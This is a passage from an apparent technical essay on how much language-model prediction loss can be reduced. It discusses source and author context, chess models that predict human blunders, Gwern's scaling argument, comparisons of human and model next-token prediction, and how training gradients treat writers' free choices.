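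Topic labels reduce the loss so little because they carry little information. There were 24 topics and 24 formats, which makes 576 combinations, so a label carries at most 9.2 bits. A perfect predictor could save no more than that, on average, over a whole document, which is less than 0.01 bits per token for a document of 1,000 tokens. An imperfect model could save more, but the topic is usually obvious after a few sentences.

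The same calculation suggests that the web addresses in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment supply more than the identity of the newspaper. A saving of 0.066 nats per token adds up to 48 bits over a 500-token article, but picking out one of 16,000 news sites takes only 14 bits. The rest of the saving must come from other words in the address, or from the model's failure to recognise the newspaper's style and subjects without the address.

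Scrambling the addresses could help to separate these explanations. Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, which still shows that two documents come from the same site but contains none of their words. The model did just as well on the ten tests as it did with the real names. Making the same change in an experiment that measures loss would show how much of the reduction comes from copying words in the address.

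Information about a text's source can also help a model predict which facts apply. Mukherjee and colleagues gave two 3-billion-parameter models a country and asked questions whose answers depend on it, such as which agency publishes the census. For the model trained with labels, naming the country shifted predictions towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for the model trained without them.

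Developers of larger models have started to use such labels too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on texts preceded by labels for their type, language, domain and source. If such a model depends on its labels as Mukherjee and colleagues' model does, its loss on unlabeled text will make it look worse at prediction than it is.

### An author's earlier writing

An author's name only identifies who wrote the text. For a perfect predictor that has already learned everything it can about a million authors, the name reduces the loss by at most 20 bits per text. The author's earlier writing can reduce it more, because it may mention a sister's name or a new job that wasn't in the training data.

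*The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) describes a statistical model of word choice trained on conference papers. Giving the model the author's name lowered its perplexity when it had been given only a little of a paper. After more of the paper, the assumption that it would resemble the author's earlier work began to limit the predictions. To compare the true author with wrong ones, the study also calculated the perplexity of 102 papers under each of 2,037 possible authors. *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models* (2019) reports that neural networks also predict better when given the author.

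Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) report the largest reduction in loss in *Human Language Modeling*. They adapted GPT-2 to read up to 8,192 tokens of a person's social media posts in order, carrying forward a summary of earlier posts. On posts by 2,000 people who weren't in the training data, its perplexity was 26.11, compared with 48.51 for an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same collection. The difference is 0.62 nats per token, or 16% of the ordinary model's loss.

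But the ordinary GPT-2 saw each post on its own. Posts are short, so it had to predict a large share of the words, such as "Mozart" at the start of a sentence, with almost no context. Any earlier text might have helped, even another person's posts from the same week, and the experiment did not control for this. Earlier posts also contain hashtags and phrases that the model can copy.

Perplexity fell a lot when the history from the same person grew from about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, and somewhat further at 8,000. This may be because the model keeps learning about the person, but it could also be learning about a conversation or event that the posts discuss.

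*Go Forth and Prosper* (Koncel-Kedziorski and Smith, 2021) replaced less useful passages in the model's context with more useful ones from earlier in the same document, beyond what the model could normally read. With the context length unchanged, perplexity fell by 7% on Wikipedia and 12% on scientific papers, or about 0.07 and 0.13 nats per token. This gain is much smaller than the one from people's earlier posts, though the kinds of text are also very different.

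### How far the savings are comparable

Loss per word and loss per token are on different scales, but percentage reductions in them can be compared because the unit cancels out.

| What the model gets | Text | Saving (nats) | Share of loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable training text, overlaps removed | Wikipedia | 0.033 per word | 1.1% |
| Searchable training text, overlaps removed | Books | 0.125 per word | 3.2% |
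| Web address, country and continent | News | 0.066 per token | 2.9% |
| The author's earlier posts | Social media | 0.62 per token | 16% |

Only the searchable text was filtered for overlaps, and only the earlier posts came with thousands of tokens of extra context, so the last row doesn't show that authors matter five times as much as facts. The database of facts can't be added to the table without its starting perplexities, and the accuracy gains from reasoning can't be converted into nats.

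The savings also can't simply be added up, because they can overlap. Suppose a columnist writes about Keynes every week. A page about Keynes might save 4 bits on the next mention of the name, and last week's column might also save 4, but the two together might save only 5. The page would then save 4 bits on its own but only 1 more if the model already had the column. To measure the overlap, an experiment has to test the model with neither, with each alone, and with both.

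The four reductions in loss in the table all come from models far weaker than today's best. A stronger model has already learned more public facts and can recognise a newspaper from fewer sentences, so a store of training text and a source label should both reduce its loss less. But even a stronger model can't have learned the private facts in somebody's earlier posts from training, so their share of the remaining loss could grow as models improve.

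## What predicting text teaches a model about authors and their mistakes

Most texts come without the author's earlier writing, so a model has to infer what it can about the author from the text itself, including which mistakes the author is likely to make. Most of the debate about how models do this relies on first principles, but there are some measurements from chess.

### Predicting a mistake and making one

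Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it.

Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Anybody with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and post the product, followed by the primes. A model that predicts text from left to right gets the product first, so it would have to factor that number to predict the primes. Similarly, scientists who write up an experiment only have to report the result, but the model has to predict it.

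People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake someone will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who makes her character's mistakes on stage without being equally error-prone herself. In his more extreme example, a person makes up nonsense words, and a hypothetical mind that has read all of that person's social media posts gives the next word, "mongo", a probability of 20%. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking the way humans do.

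Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agrees in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that human ability sets no upper limit on a model's ability, but argues that the difficulty of a task is weak evidence of what a particular model will learn from it. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, for example, and we can't infer much about their abilities from that. A model has limited computing power and has to use it where it reduces the loss most.

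Kulveit distinguishes systematic errors from random ones. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one and so writes 52 − 38 = 26. The simplest way to predict such errors is often to carry out the same faulty procedure. Another pupil subtracts correctly but types a random wrong digit in one answer out of fifty. No realistic predictor could learn which answer will be wrong or which digit the pupil will type, so the best it can do is assign 98% probability to the right answer and 2% to slips. Even if a mind with unlimited resources could predict the slips, training would put no marginal pressure on a model to learn how.

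Yudkowsky answered that he only meant the post to show that being human isn't enough to do the model's task. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* supports this with two experiments in which people predicted web text consistently worse than fairly small language models. How a model predicts errors is still disputed. It could reproduce the process that led to the error, or represent the right answer and predict that the writer will miss it.

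Either way, the model has to work out whose errors to expect. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) had already described much of language modelling as working out which abilities not to show at the moment and which mistakes the particular writer would make. In the subtraction example, the model has to tell from the earlier answers which pupil is writing.

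To find out whether a model has an ability that its answers don't show, nostalgebraist recommends training the model, or a small part added to it, directly on a task that needs the ability.

### A model that reads only game records

It is hard to measure what the writer of an ordinary text knew. This is easier in chess, where the position on the board stands for the world, the player for the author, and the move for the text. Computers can work out which move was best, and a rating measures each player's skill. Ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, and a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of the time.

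In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character without being given the rules or the state of the board.

Karvonen then trained linear probes on the models' activations. On the larger, 50-million-parameter model, the best probe correctly identified what was on 99.6% of the squares. Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. On an untrained network, the same kinds of probe scored 75% and 69%.

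The model also uses its representation of the board. Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and erased it from the activations, without changing the game record. The share of the model's moves that would be legal without that piece rose from 41% to 92%.

To test the model's representation of skill, Karvonen subtracted its average activations in games between weak players from those in games between strong ones. Adding this "skill vector" while the model played raised its win rate against a weak version of the chess program Stockfish only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the vector reduced the win rate to 11.9%.

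The vector helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves. It raised the model's win rate in these games from 16.7% to 43.2%, recovering half of the drop from its win rate in games without random openings. One explanation for the drop is that random moves look like the moves of weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves. Unfamiliar positions probably caused some of it too. But Karvonen added the same vector in every position, so the vector can't have supplied the good moves for each one, and the model must already have been able to play better than it did.

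### What each kind of knowledge adds

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) measured how often different chess programs predict the move a person played. Stockfish and Leela both look for the best move, so they predict human moves only insofar as people play well. Maia has the same kind of neural network as Leela, but it learned from human games instead of by playing against itself. Its nine versions cover ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each was trained on 12 million games between players of similar skill.

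*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes both players' ratings as input. It tested all of these programs on the same games. The table shows averages over three groups of players, from those rated below 1600 to those above 2000. The fourth row is calculated from each group's results.

| Predictor | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Stockfish (best version tested) | 40.4% |
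| Leela (best version tested) | 44.5% |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1500 | 51.4% |
| Maia, best version for each group | 52.4% |
| Maia-2 | 53.3% |

A chess player has more than 30 legal moves to choose from on average, so guessing their move at random would be right about 3% of the time. Knowing which moves are good raises this to about 44%, and learning what people tend to play adds another 7 points. Choosing the version of Maia that suits the player's skill adds only 1 point. Similarly, when Tang and colleagues removed the component of Maia-2 that combines the ratings with the position, accuracy fell by 1 point.

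These steps don't cleanly separate the contributions of world modelling and author modelling. Many moves, such as recapturing a piece, are both good and popular, so a model could predict them from either kind of knowledge. Without information about where the pieces are, a model could predict very little from people's habits.

Still, more chess ability doesn't always mean better predictions of people. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues let Maia search through possible continuations, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Weakening a program doesn't make it play more like a person either, since the strongest versions of Stockfish predicted even weak players' moves better than most of the weaker versions did.

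Maia has learned some systematic human errors. People tend to favour forceful moves, such as captures and checks, over quieter ones that may be better, and *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia recommends more forceful moves than Leela does. The paper also found most of the other human biases it examined in Maia, but not the reluctance to move pieces backwards.

Knowing the individual player improves prediction further. According to *Matilda* (2026), earlier researchers raised Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 points by training it further on at least 5,000 of one player's games. With only about 1,000 games, the further-trained model was often worse than the original Maia. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) gained about 1.9 points from only 20 games by starting from similar players.

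Researchers can also recognise players from their games with high accuracy. This is compatible with such small gains in prediction, because identifying somebody requires only a little evidence from each move. Suppose knowing a player's style would save 0.05 bits per move. Over ten games of 40 moves each, this adds up to 20 bits, about enough to pick one player out of a million. But Maia-2's loss is about 2 bits per move, so the saving is only 2.5%.

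### Where better models improve

Maia-3, from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues' *Chessformer* (2026), is the most accurate predictor of human chess moves so far. It has 79 million parameters, and its top guess is correct for 57.1% of moves in a collection of fast games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Some of the 43% of moves it gets wrong may still be predictable.

Accuracy in predicting the moves of weak and intermediate players seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues think these players' moves are easy to model but inconsistent, so a better model can't predict them much more accurately. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves takes a deeper understanding of the game. A larger model therefore improves predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones.

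Much of the remaining loss may come from weak players' inconsistent choices, but the next reduction comes mainly from learning to predict strong players' good moves.

Monroe and colleagues found that a small version of Maia-3 predicted players' moves better when it was given the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gains at low ratings. Giving it 31 previous positions brought no further improvement. The current position contains nearly everything that matters for choosing a good move, so most of the gain probably comes from what the earlier moves reveal about the player's plans and habits.

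The 50% ceiling is inferred from the results of existing models, much like the fitted floor for text. It also depends on what information the model has. A predictor trained on thousands of one person's games may be able to predict choices that seem random given only the player's rating.

Accuracy is a crude measure too, because it counts only the top guess. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that it misses the natural variability of human decisions. A small gain in accuracy can accompany a larger improvement in loss. Tang and colleagues report an average perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for the best version of Maia. Maia-2's loss is therefore lower by 0.14 nats per move, or 9%, although its accuracy is only about 2 points higher.

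### What the model represents when it predicts a blunder

These results show that models learn to predict mistakes, but not how they do it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Maia-2 to find out. It collects more than a million positions in which the model predicts a blunder when given a low rating and the best move when given a high one. The position and the model's parameters stay the same, so only the rating can account for the change.

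Jiao and colleagues tested whether Maia-2's activations contain less information about the position when the rating is low, as they should if the model predicts a weak player's blunder by failing to represent what the player misses. They used probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were right 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

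They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a choice of move. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share was still 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on activations produced with the highest rating. A single layer can only reweight information already in the activations, so they contained most of what the model needed to find the best move even when it predicted the blunder.

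Jiao and colleagues trained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts, which suggests that they had not simply become better at chess in general. The researchers also amplified the features most associated with a concept, without retraining. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features.

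This is much closer to Yudkowsky's actress than to a model that misses what the player misses. But it doesn't refute Kulveit, because the concepts are simple facts about the current position. A weak player may see that a piece is under threat and still misjudge what to do about it, and Maia-2 may reproduce that misjudgement. Tang and colleagues had found signs of this earlier. Their probe for how good the position is overall became less accurate after the rating entered the computation, especially when the rating was low.

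Maia-2's design also makes it likely to keep simple facts about the board, because the first part of the network processes the board before receiving the player's rating, and the same network has to predict strong players too. A model trained only on beginners would benefit less from representing what beginners miss. Language models are more like Maia-2 than like such a model, because they learn from experts as well as beginners, but Jiao and colleagues haven't tested whether language models predict mistakes in the same way.

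### From chess to ordinary text

Language models can infer a lot about a writer from ordinary text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested how well nine models could infer attributes such as age, sex, location, occupation and income from Reddit users' comments. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. All the models did worse on examples that people had rated harder.

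A few casual remarks can reveal a lot about their author. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a complaint about traffic near the "Industrial Area" that also mentions the evening prayer and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. These details suggest that the writer lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33 years old. Removing names from a text therefore offers limited privacy protection, as *Beyond PII* (2025) notes. Inferring the writer's location also requires knowing about Doha, which shows how much modelling an author can depend on modelling the world.

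These tests show that models learn to infer things about authors, but not how much this reduces their loss. They measure a model's answers to questions about the writer. The model may make little use of this information when it predicts the next word, or the information may rarely help. As with chess players, many small clues can together identify a writer even if each one barely improves a prediction.

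Author and source labels can save a model little even when modelling authors is important, because the model may already have inferred the same information from the text. Suppose a text contains twenty words that are spelled differently in British and American English, and half of all writers use each spelling. A model that doesn't use the earlier spellings to predict the later ones loses 1 bit on each word, or 20 bits in total. A model that does use them loses 1 bit on the first word and nothing on the other nineteen. Giving this second model the writer's nationality saves only 1 bit, although inferring the writer's spelling habits has already saved 19.

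A good way to measure the benefit would be to stop a model from using what it has inferred about the writer and see how much its loss rises. Karvonen did something similar by adding or subtracting a skill vector to change the model's estimate of the player's skill, but measured how often the model won, not how well it predicted human moves.

There is less evidence that models match the errors in ordinary text they have read. Burns and colleagues' experiment with wrongly answered questions doesn't settle the matter, because correctly answered questions had much the same effect. A fair test would compare passages of the same length, subject and style that differ only in the number of mistakes. It would also need the writers' real continuations, because predicting more errors lowers the loss only if the writers go on to make more.

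Slips probably account for at most about 5% of a strong model's loss on well-edited text, so predicting them better could reduce the loss only slightly. False beliefs could matter more, because they affect what people say as well as how they spell it, but nobody has measured their share of the loss.

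## Whether small gains in loss can carry large gains in understanding

A skill can account for a tiny share of the loss and still matter a great deal to the model's users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern built an influential argument on this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about OpenAI's GPT-3.

Gwern describes training as a series of stages. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character. The loss falls to about 5 bits once the model learns how common each letter is, to 3 or 4 once it learns which words exist, and to a little under 3 once it learns which words go together. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. After that, each additional 0.1-bit reduction takes longer, because the remaining errors are rarer and depend on text further back.

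Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest". One of his examples is a sentence about a woman called Janelle, who eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that picks "he" or "she" at random has a loss of 1 bit on the pronoun. Always getting the pronoun right lowers the average loss over the 73-character sentence by only 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the difference. Other mistakes, such as calling somebody alive and then dead ten sentences later, add even less to the average loss.

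The argument has four premises:

1. Models learn surface regularities first.
2. Once they have learned these, the loss that a better model could still remove comes mostly from failures of reasoning and missing knowledge of the world.
3. Small reductions in that loss therefore bring large gains in ability.
4. Models that people can actually build will achieve those reductions.

Models learn in roughly the order Gwern describes. Oh and colleagues found that models of every size learned to predict the most common words first and rarer ones later. But predicting a rare word doesn't necessarily take understanding, since a model can predict many names from memory. Gwern also mentions the worry that a model might keep absorbing literal facts and never learn to reason.

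The second premise is weaker because it relies on elimination, which requires the shallow regularities to run out. But they also have a long tail, which includes one writer's fondness for semicolons and the standard footer of one website. At the central estimate of the floor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a reducible loss of about 24 bits per 1,000 characters. That loss could come from guessing 24 pronouns at random, or equally from slightly misjudging style.

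For the third premise, Gwern points to GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt much better than GPT-2 could. He writes that the loss halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.30 nats, so the drop was about 25%, though the two losses were measured on different texts. If anything, the correction strengthens his argument, because the same new abilities came with a smaller reduction in loss.

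### A sliver too thin to reach

In 2021 nostalgebraist accepted most of this argument, agreeing that loss would keep falling with more data and computing power and might reach the entropy of text. On this view, a model that predicted text perfectly would also need a large share of all human abilities, including the ability to write a textbook on étale cohomology, a branch of advanced mathematics, because such textbooks are among the texts it predicts.

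People disagreed about whether real models would reach a low enough loss soon enough to matter. The abilities people care about might all depend on the last small reduction in loss before the text entropy. That reduction could be so small that researchers would need vastly larger test sets to distinguish it from sampling noise.

In the scaling-law fits by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, making a model ten times larger removes between 36% and 51% of the reducible loss. One or two tenfold increases in size would therefore be enough for an ability that appears once DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's reducible loss has halved, while an ability that appears only in the last 1% would take between six and ten. The loss curve is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one we are in.

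nostalgebraist also doubted that GPT-3 was much smarter than its predecessors. With 10 to 100 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. So the small models might already have had these abilities, and scale might only have made them easier to bring out. A larger model is also better at guessing which task a prompt is asking for, and this can look like getting better at the task.

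The post therefore predicted that larger models would be very useful but "banal". They would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. The post was an unfinished draft, and nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed it when publishing it.

The prediction about reasoning turned out to be wrong. Large models now prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. But this doesn't show that the abilities came from reducing the last bits of prediction loss, because lower loss on ordinary text was only one contributor. Developers also train these models to solve problems with checkable answers, and let them reason at length before they respond.

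### Image models close to their floor

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, report an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of loss. They trained transformers on about 100 million web images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, to predict each image one colour value at a time (three per pixel, 3,072 in all). Beyond about 10 million parameters, the curve of loss against model size looked nearly flat.

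They then turned these models into classifiers by removing the last layer, averaging the activations over the whole image and adding a new layer that chooses among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They trained the whole network on these pictures. For comparison, they did the same with networks of equal size that had not been trained to predict pixels.

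The classifiers kept improving with size, following a power law well past the point where the pixel loss seemed to level off. Pretraining on pixel prediction made almost no difference to small models but helped large ones a lot. Henighan and colleagues conclude that the "last few bits" above the floor contain much of what matters about an image's meaning.

These gains are much larger than a few bits. According to the paper's fit, a model with 10 million parameters has a reducible loss of 0.21 nats per colour value, or about 650 nats per image. Going from 10 million to 400 million parameters lowers the loss by about 250 nats per image, while a label with 1,000 possible values contains at most 6.9 nats. The curve looks flat only because the total loss is about 7,400 nats per image. The largest models came within a few nats of the irreducible loss on 8-by-8 images, but the paper tested classification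 only at the higher resolution.

The result still shows that a 3% drop in loss can accompany a substantial gain in recognising what a picture shows. In the same study, a caption lowered the loss of billion-parameter models by about 8 nats per image, out of roughly 6,600. Much of what people would call a picture's content may therefore make up only about a thousandth of the loss, although many of the captions had little to do with their pictures.

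The experiment doesn't show that the lower pixel loss caused the better classification. Henighan and colleagues suggest that learning to predict pixels may mainly keep a large network from overfitting the labelled images, and the large networks trained from scratch did overfit. A better test would compare networks of the same size whose pixel training was stopped at different losses.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking generative image pretraining*, rule out part of this alternative by leaving the network unchanged and training only a linear classifier on its activations. Accuracy again rose predictably with computing power. They forecast 46.39% for a larger model and measured 46.41%. The best balance between model size and data was nearly the same for pixel loss as for classification. But the models needed relatively more data to complete half-finished images well, so the way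 to lower the loss with the least computing power isn't the best way to improve every ability.

A single pixel carries almost no information about what is in a picture, and most of the loss in predicting pixels comes from texture and noise. An image model can therefore get much better at recognising objects while its total loss hardly changes. A word such as "cat" carries much more information about content, so a larger share of the loss on text probably has to do with meaning, and gains in understanding should be easier to see in the average loss.

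### Loss and ability in text

Henighan and colleagues couldn't repeat the test near the floor for text, because even the largest language models of 2020 showed no sign of one. They did study computer-generated mathematics problems, where the question determines the answer, so the entropy is zero. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on problems harder than any they had trained on, so size helped only by lowering the loss.

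The link between loss and ability is often just as close for ordinary text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes, trained with several methods for stretching a limited supply of text. The models' average scores on five tests of reading and common sense fall on a single curve when plotted against loss in bits per byte. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study with a similar result for models that differ in architecture and tokenizer, as long as they learned from the same data. But they also cite their own earlier finding that as few as 39% of individual tasks improve reliably with scale.

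There are other exceptions. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models with similar losses performed differently on reasoning tasks after further training, and some performed worse than models with higher loss. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), the loss of models trained on chemical formulas kept falling with scale, but the gains on practical tasks varied widely.

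None of this tests whether removing the last bits of loss adds more ability than removing earlier ones. A test would measure how much ability a fixed reduction in loss adds at different points on the curve. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a measurement at one point. Among models with 150 million parameters and a loss of about 3.8, a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to a difference of only 1 or 2 percentage points in average test accuracy. If Gwern is right, the same 0.05 reduction should improve accuracy more at a lower loss.

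Even a steeper curve would be hard to interpret. Accuracy on a test usually rises slowly while a model is near chance, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. A reduction in loss may therefore seem especially valuable just because the test is the right difficulty for that model.

### People predict text worse than small models

Gwern also compares models with people, putting human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and asking how anyone could deny that a model with a lower loss truly understands everything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base now has a loss of 0.48 bits per byte on web pages. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the texts differ, but the larger problem is that the argument assumes people are good at predicting text.

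*Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, by Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues (2022, revised 2024), describes two experiments. In the first, 60 people read random passages of web text and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, did better than every participant.

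Counting only the top guess ignores most of what a model learns, so the second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, the 54 participants saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from a small version of GPT-2. They rated how likely each candidate was, choosing from eleven options between 1% and 99%.

Such comparisons are enough to recover a probability. Suppose there are only three candidates, and somebody thinks the right one is twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. Its probability is then 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 57%. With a full vocabulary, Shlegeris and colleagues had to estimate the sum in the denominator from about ten alternatives per passage, weighted by how often the small model would produce them.

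They conclude from both experiments that people predict consistently worse than GPT-2-large or GPT-Neo-1.3B, two models far smaller than GPT-3. There are several objections:

- **Tokens are unfamiliar.** People don't naturally divide text the way a model does. When the first experiment counts only tokens that are whole words, the gap shrinks considerably. This filter also removes many rare names, so some of the change may have another cause.
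- **People are bad at stating probabilities.** The perplexity estimate punishes someone who says 90% when 99.9% would be right, and the website didn't even allow 99.9%. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand.
- **Nobody has practised much.** Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still got only 26% to 32% right. But when a program beats the best Go players, it beats people who have trained for years and whom tournaments have selected from millions. Token prediction has no such champions.

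Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people could beat GPT-2-small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but that even the best would very probably lose to much larger models. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives reasons for the models' advantage that support this view. A child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. The model is therefore much more likely than a typical reader to identify Tupelo as Elvis Presley's birthplace. Unlike people, models can also retrieve the exact words of a passage many pages back.

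GPT-2 predicts text about as well as people or better, but people write far more coherently. Writing requires finding only one sensible continuation, while predicting well requires giving the right probabilities to all of them, and much of this has nothing to do with making sense. Suppose a model saves a tenth of a bit per token over a careful reader on a 1,000-token passage because it better estimates how often people use each word. If it then loses 4 bits to the reader at each of five places where prediction depends on understanding the passage, its total loss is still 80 bits lower.

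Low average loss therefore doesn't show that a model understands what it predicts. This refutes the comparison with people, but the last small reductions in loss could still require deep understanding. The model in the example has the lower loss because its failures of understanding add so little to the average.

### A hard task that is easy to do badly

Arguments like Gwern's often begin with what perfect prediction would require, as does Yudkowsky's example of a text that gives a product and then its two prime factors. In the 2023 forum debate about his post, one commenter answered with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher. Playing this game perfectly requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense it is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that picks its moves at random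 wins a third of the time. If a trained program wins 33% of its games, we can't infer anything about what it has learned from the difficulty of perfect play.

The same goes for prediction loss. If the opponent chooses at random, a model that ignores the encrypted message loses log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, on each move. All of this loss is reducible in principle, as with the output of a pseudorandom generator, but the model's loss doesn't fall until it breaks the cipher.

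Not all text is like this. A model that can't yet follow a long proof may manage a short one, which lowers its loss slightly. Gwern's essay relies on such intermediate problems, which are similar enough for a general method to work on them but too varied to memorize. The analogy doesn't refute this part of the argument, but it does show that the argument depends on these intermediate problems and not only on the claim that a perfect predictor would have to understand everything.

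### How soon an ideal judge could tell

The reducible loss also determines how long a model's writing could pass for human. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed this interpretation in 2023, and Yuxi Liu explains the derivation in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (2024).

A hypothetical judge knows exactly how likely people are to write any given text, and how likely the model is. The judge starts with even odds on whether a text is human or the model's. When people are three times as likely as the model to write the next word, the odds that the text is human triple. On a logarithmic scale, the judge adds log p − log q at each word, where p is the word's probability under human writing and q is its probability under the model. If the text is human, the average amount added per word is the divergence of q from p, which is the reducible loss.

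With a reducible loss of g nats per byte, the judge therefore needs about

n ≈ ln(10)/g

bytes to reach odds of ten to one. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, g is 0.0165 at the central estimate of the floor, so n is 2.303/0.0165, or about 140 bytes. That is roughly 25 words. Halving the reducible loss would double the length.

This is only a typical length, because the odds fluctuate as the text continues and some passages reveal the author much sooner than others. The length also depends heavily on the floor. At the lowest floor in the range, the gap is 0.074 nats per byte and 31 bytes are enough, while at the highest floor the gap is zero and no amount of text would be enough.

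Real judges are much slower, because nobody knows these probabilities. Liu estimated how much slower from *Human or Not?*, a game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a program. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens. Liu infers that they gathered evidence 5 to 14 times as slowly as an ideal judge would. This estimate is rough because it uses a scaling law to guess the reducible loss of GPT-4, which was only one of the models in the game. A judge ten times slower than the ideal would need about 1,400 bytes of DeepSeek's web text.

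The ideal judge uses every difference between the model's text and human text, including differences unrelated to knowledge, so identifying the model within 25 words doesn't show that it lacks much knowledge. The same judge could quickly tell apart two equally knowledgeable columnists. Suppose people choose "but" over "however" 60% of the time in some context, and the model predicts 50%. Each such choice gives the judge 0.02 nats of evidence on average. If the model misjudged every token by this much, that would account for a quarter of its reducible loss, even with no missing facts or failed inferences.

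Liu nevertheless uses the calculation to forecast when AI will be able to do science. The standard is a model whose papers reviewers can't distinguish from human ones. Under the scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, training such a model would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence almost certainly won't be a scaled-up GPT. But a model can do good research in a style that no human scientist would use, so meeting this standard may be far harder than doing good science.

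## Which kind of learning is rewarded when little loss remains

Most of the remaining loss on web pages is probably unavoidable, and much of it probably comes from writers' free choices. Training changes a model only in ways that lower the loss, and nothing a model learns about writers can lower the loss on a truly free choice below that choice's entropy. So further training won't necessarily teach a model mainly about writers.

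### Why random choices don't steer training

A language model gives every possible next token a score z and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Once the training program sees which token came next, it calculates a gradient for each score, which is how fast the loss would rise if that score rose. It then adjusts the model to shift the scores the other way. The gradient is qᵢ − 1 for the token that came next and qᵢ for every other token. Over many texts, token i comes next with its true probability pᵢ, so its average gradient is

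qᵢ − pᵢ

Suppose writers in some context choose "but" 60% of the time and "however" 40%, and the model gives each a probability of 50%. The gradient on the score for "but" is −0.5 whenever a writer chooses "but" and +0.5 whenever a writer chooses "however". The average is −0.1, so training gradually raises the score. Once the model gives "but" a probability of 60%, the two gradients are −0.4 and +0.6, and since the first occurs 60% of the time, they average to zero. Training then stops shifting the prediction on average, even though the loss is still 0.97 bits per choice.

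The individual shifts continue, and they act as noise. Free choice can therefore slow down the learning of everything else, because weak patterns are harder to detect in noise, but it doesn't direct the model towards learning about the people who choose. (The cancellation fails for texts that the model sees again and again, because the same choice then follows every time. This is how Shin and Kim's transformer came to memorize random symbols.)

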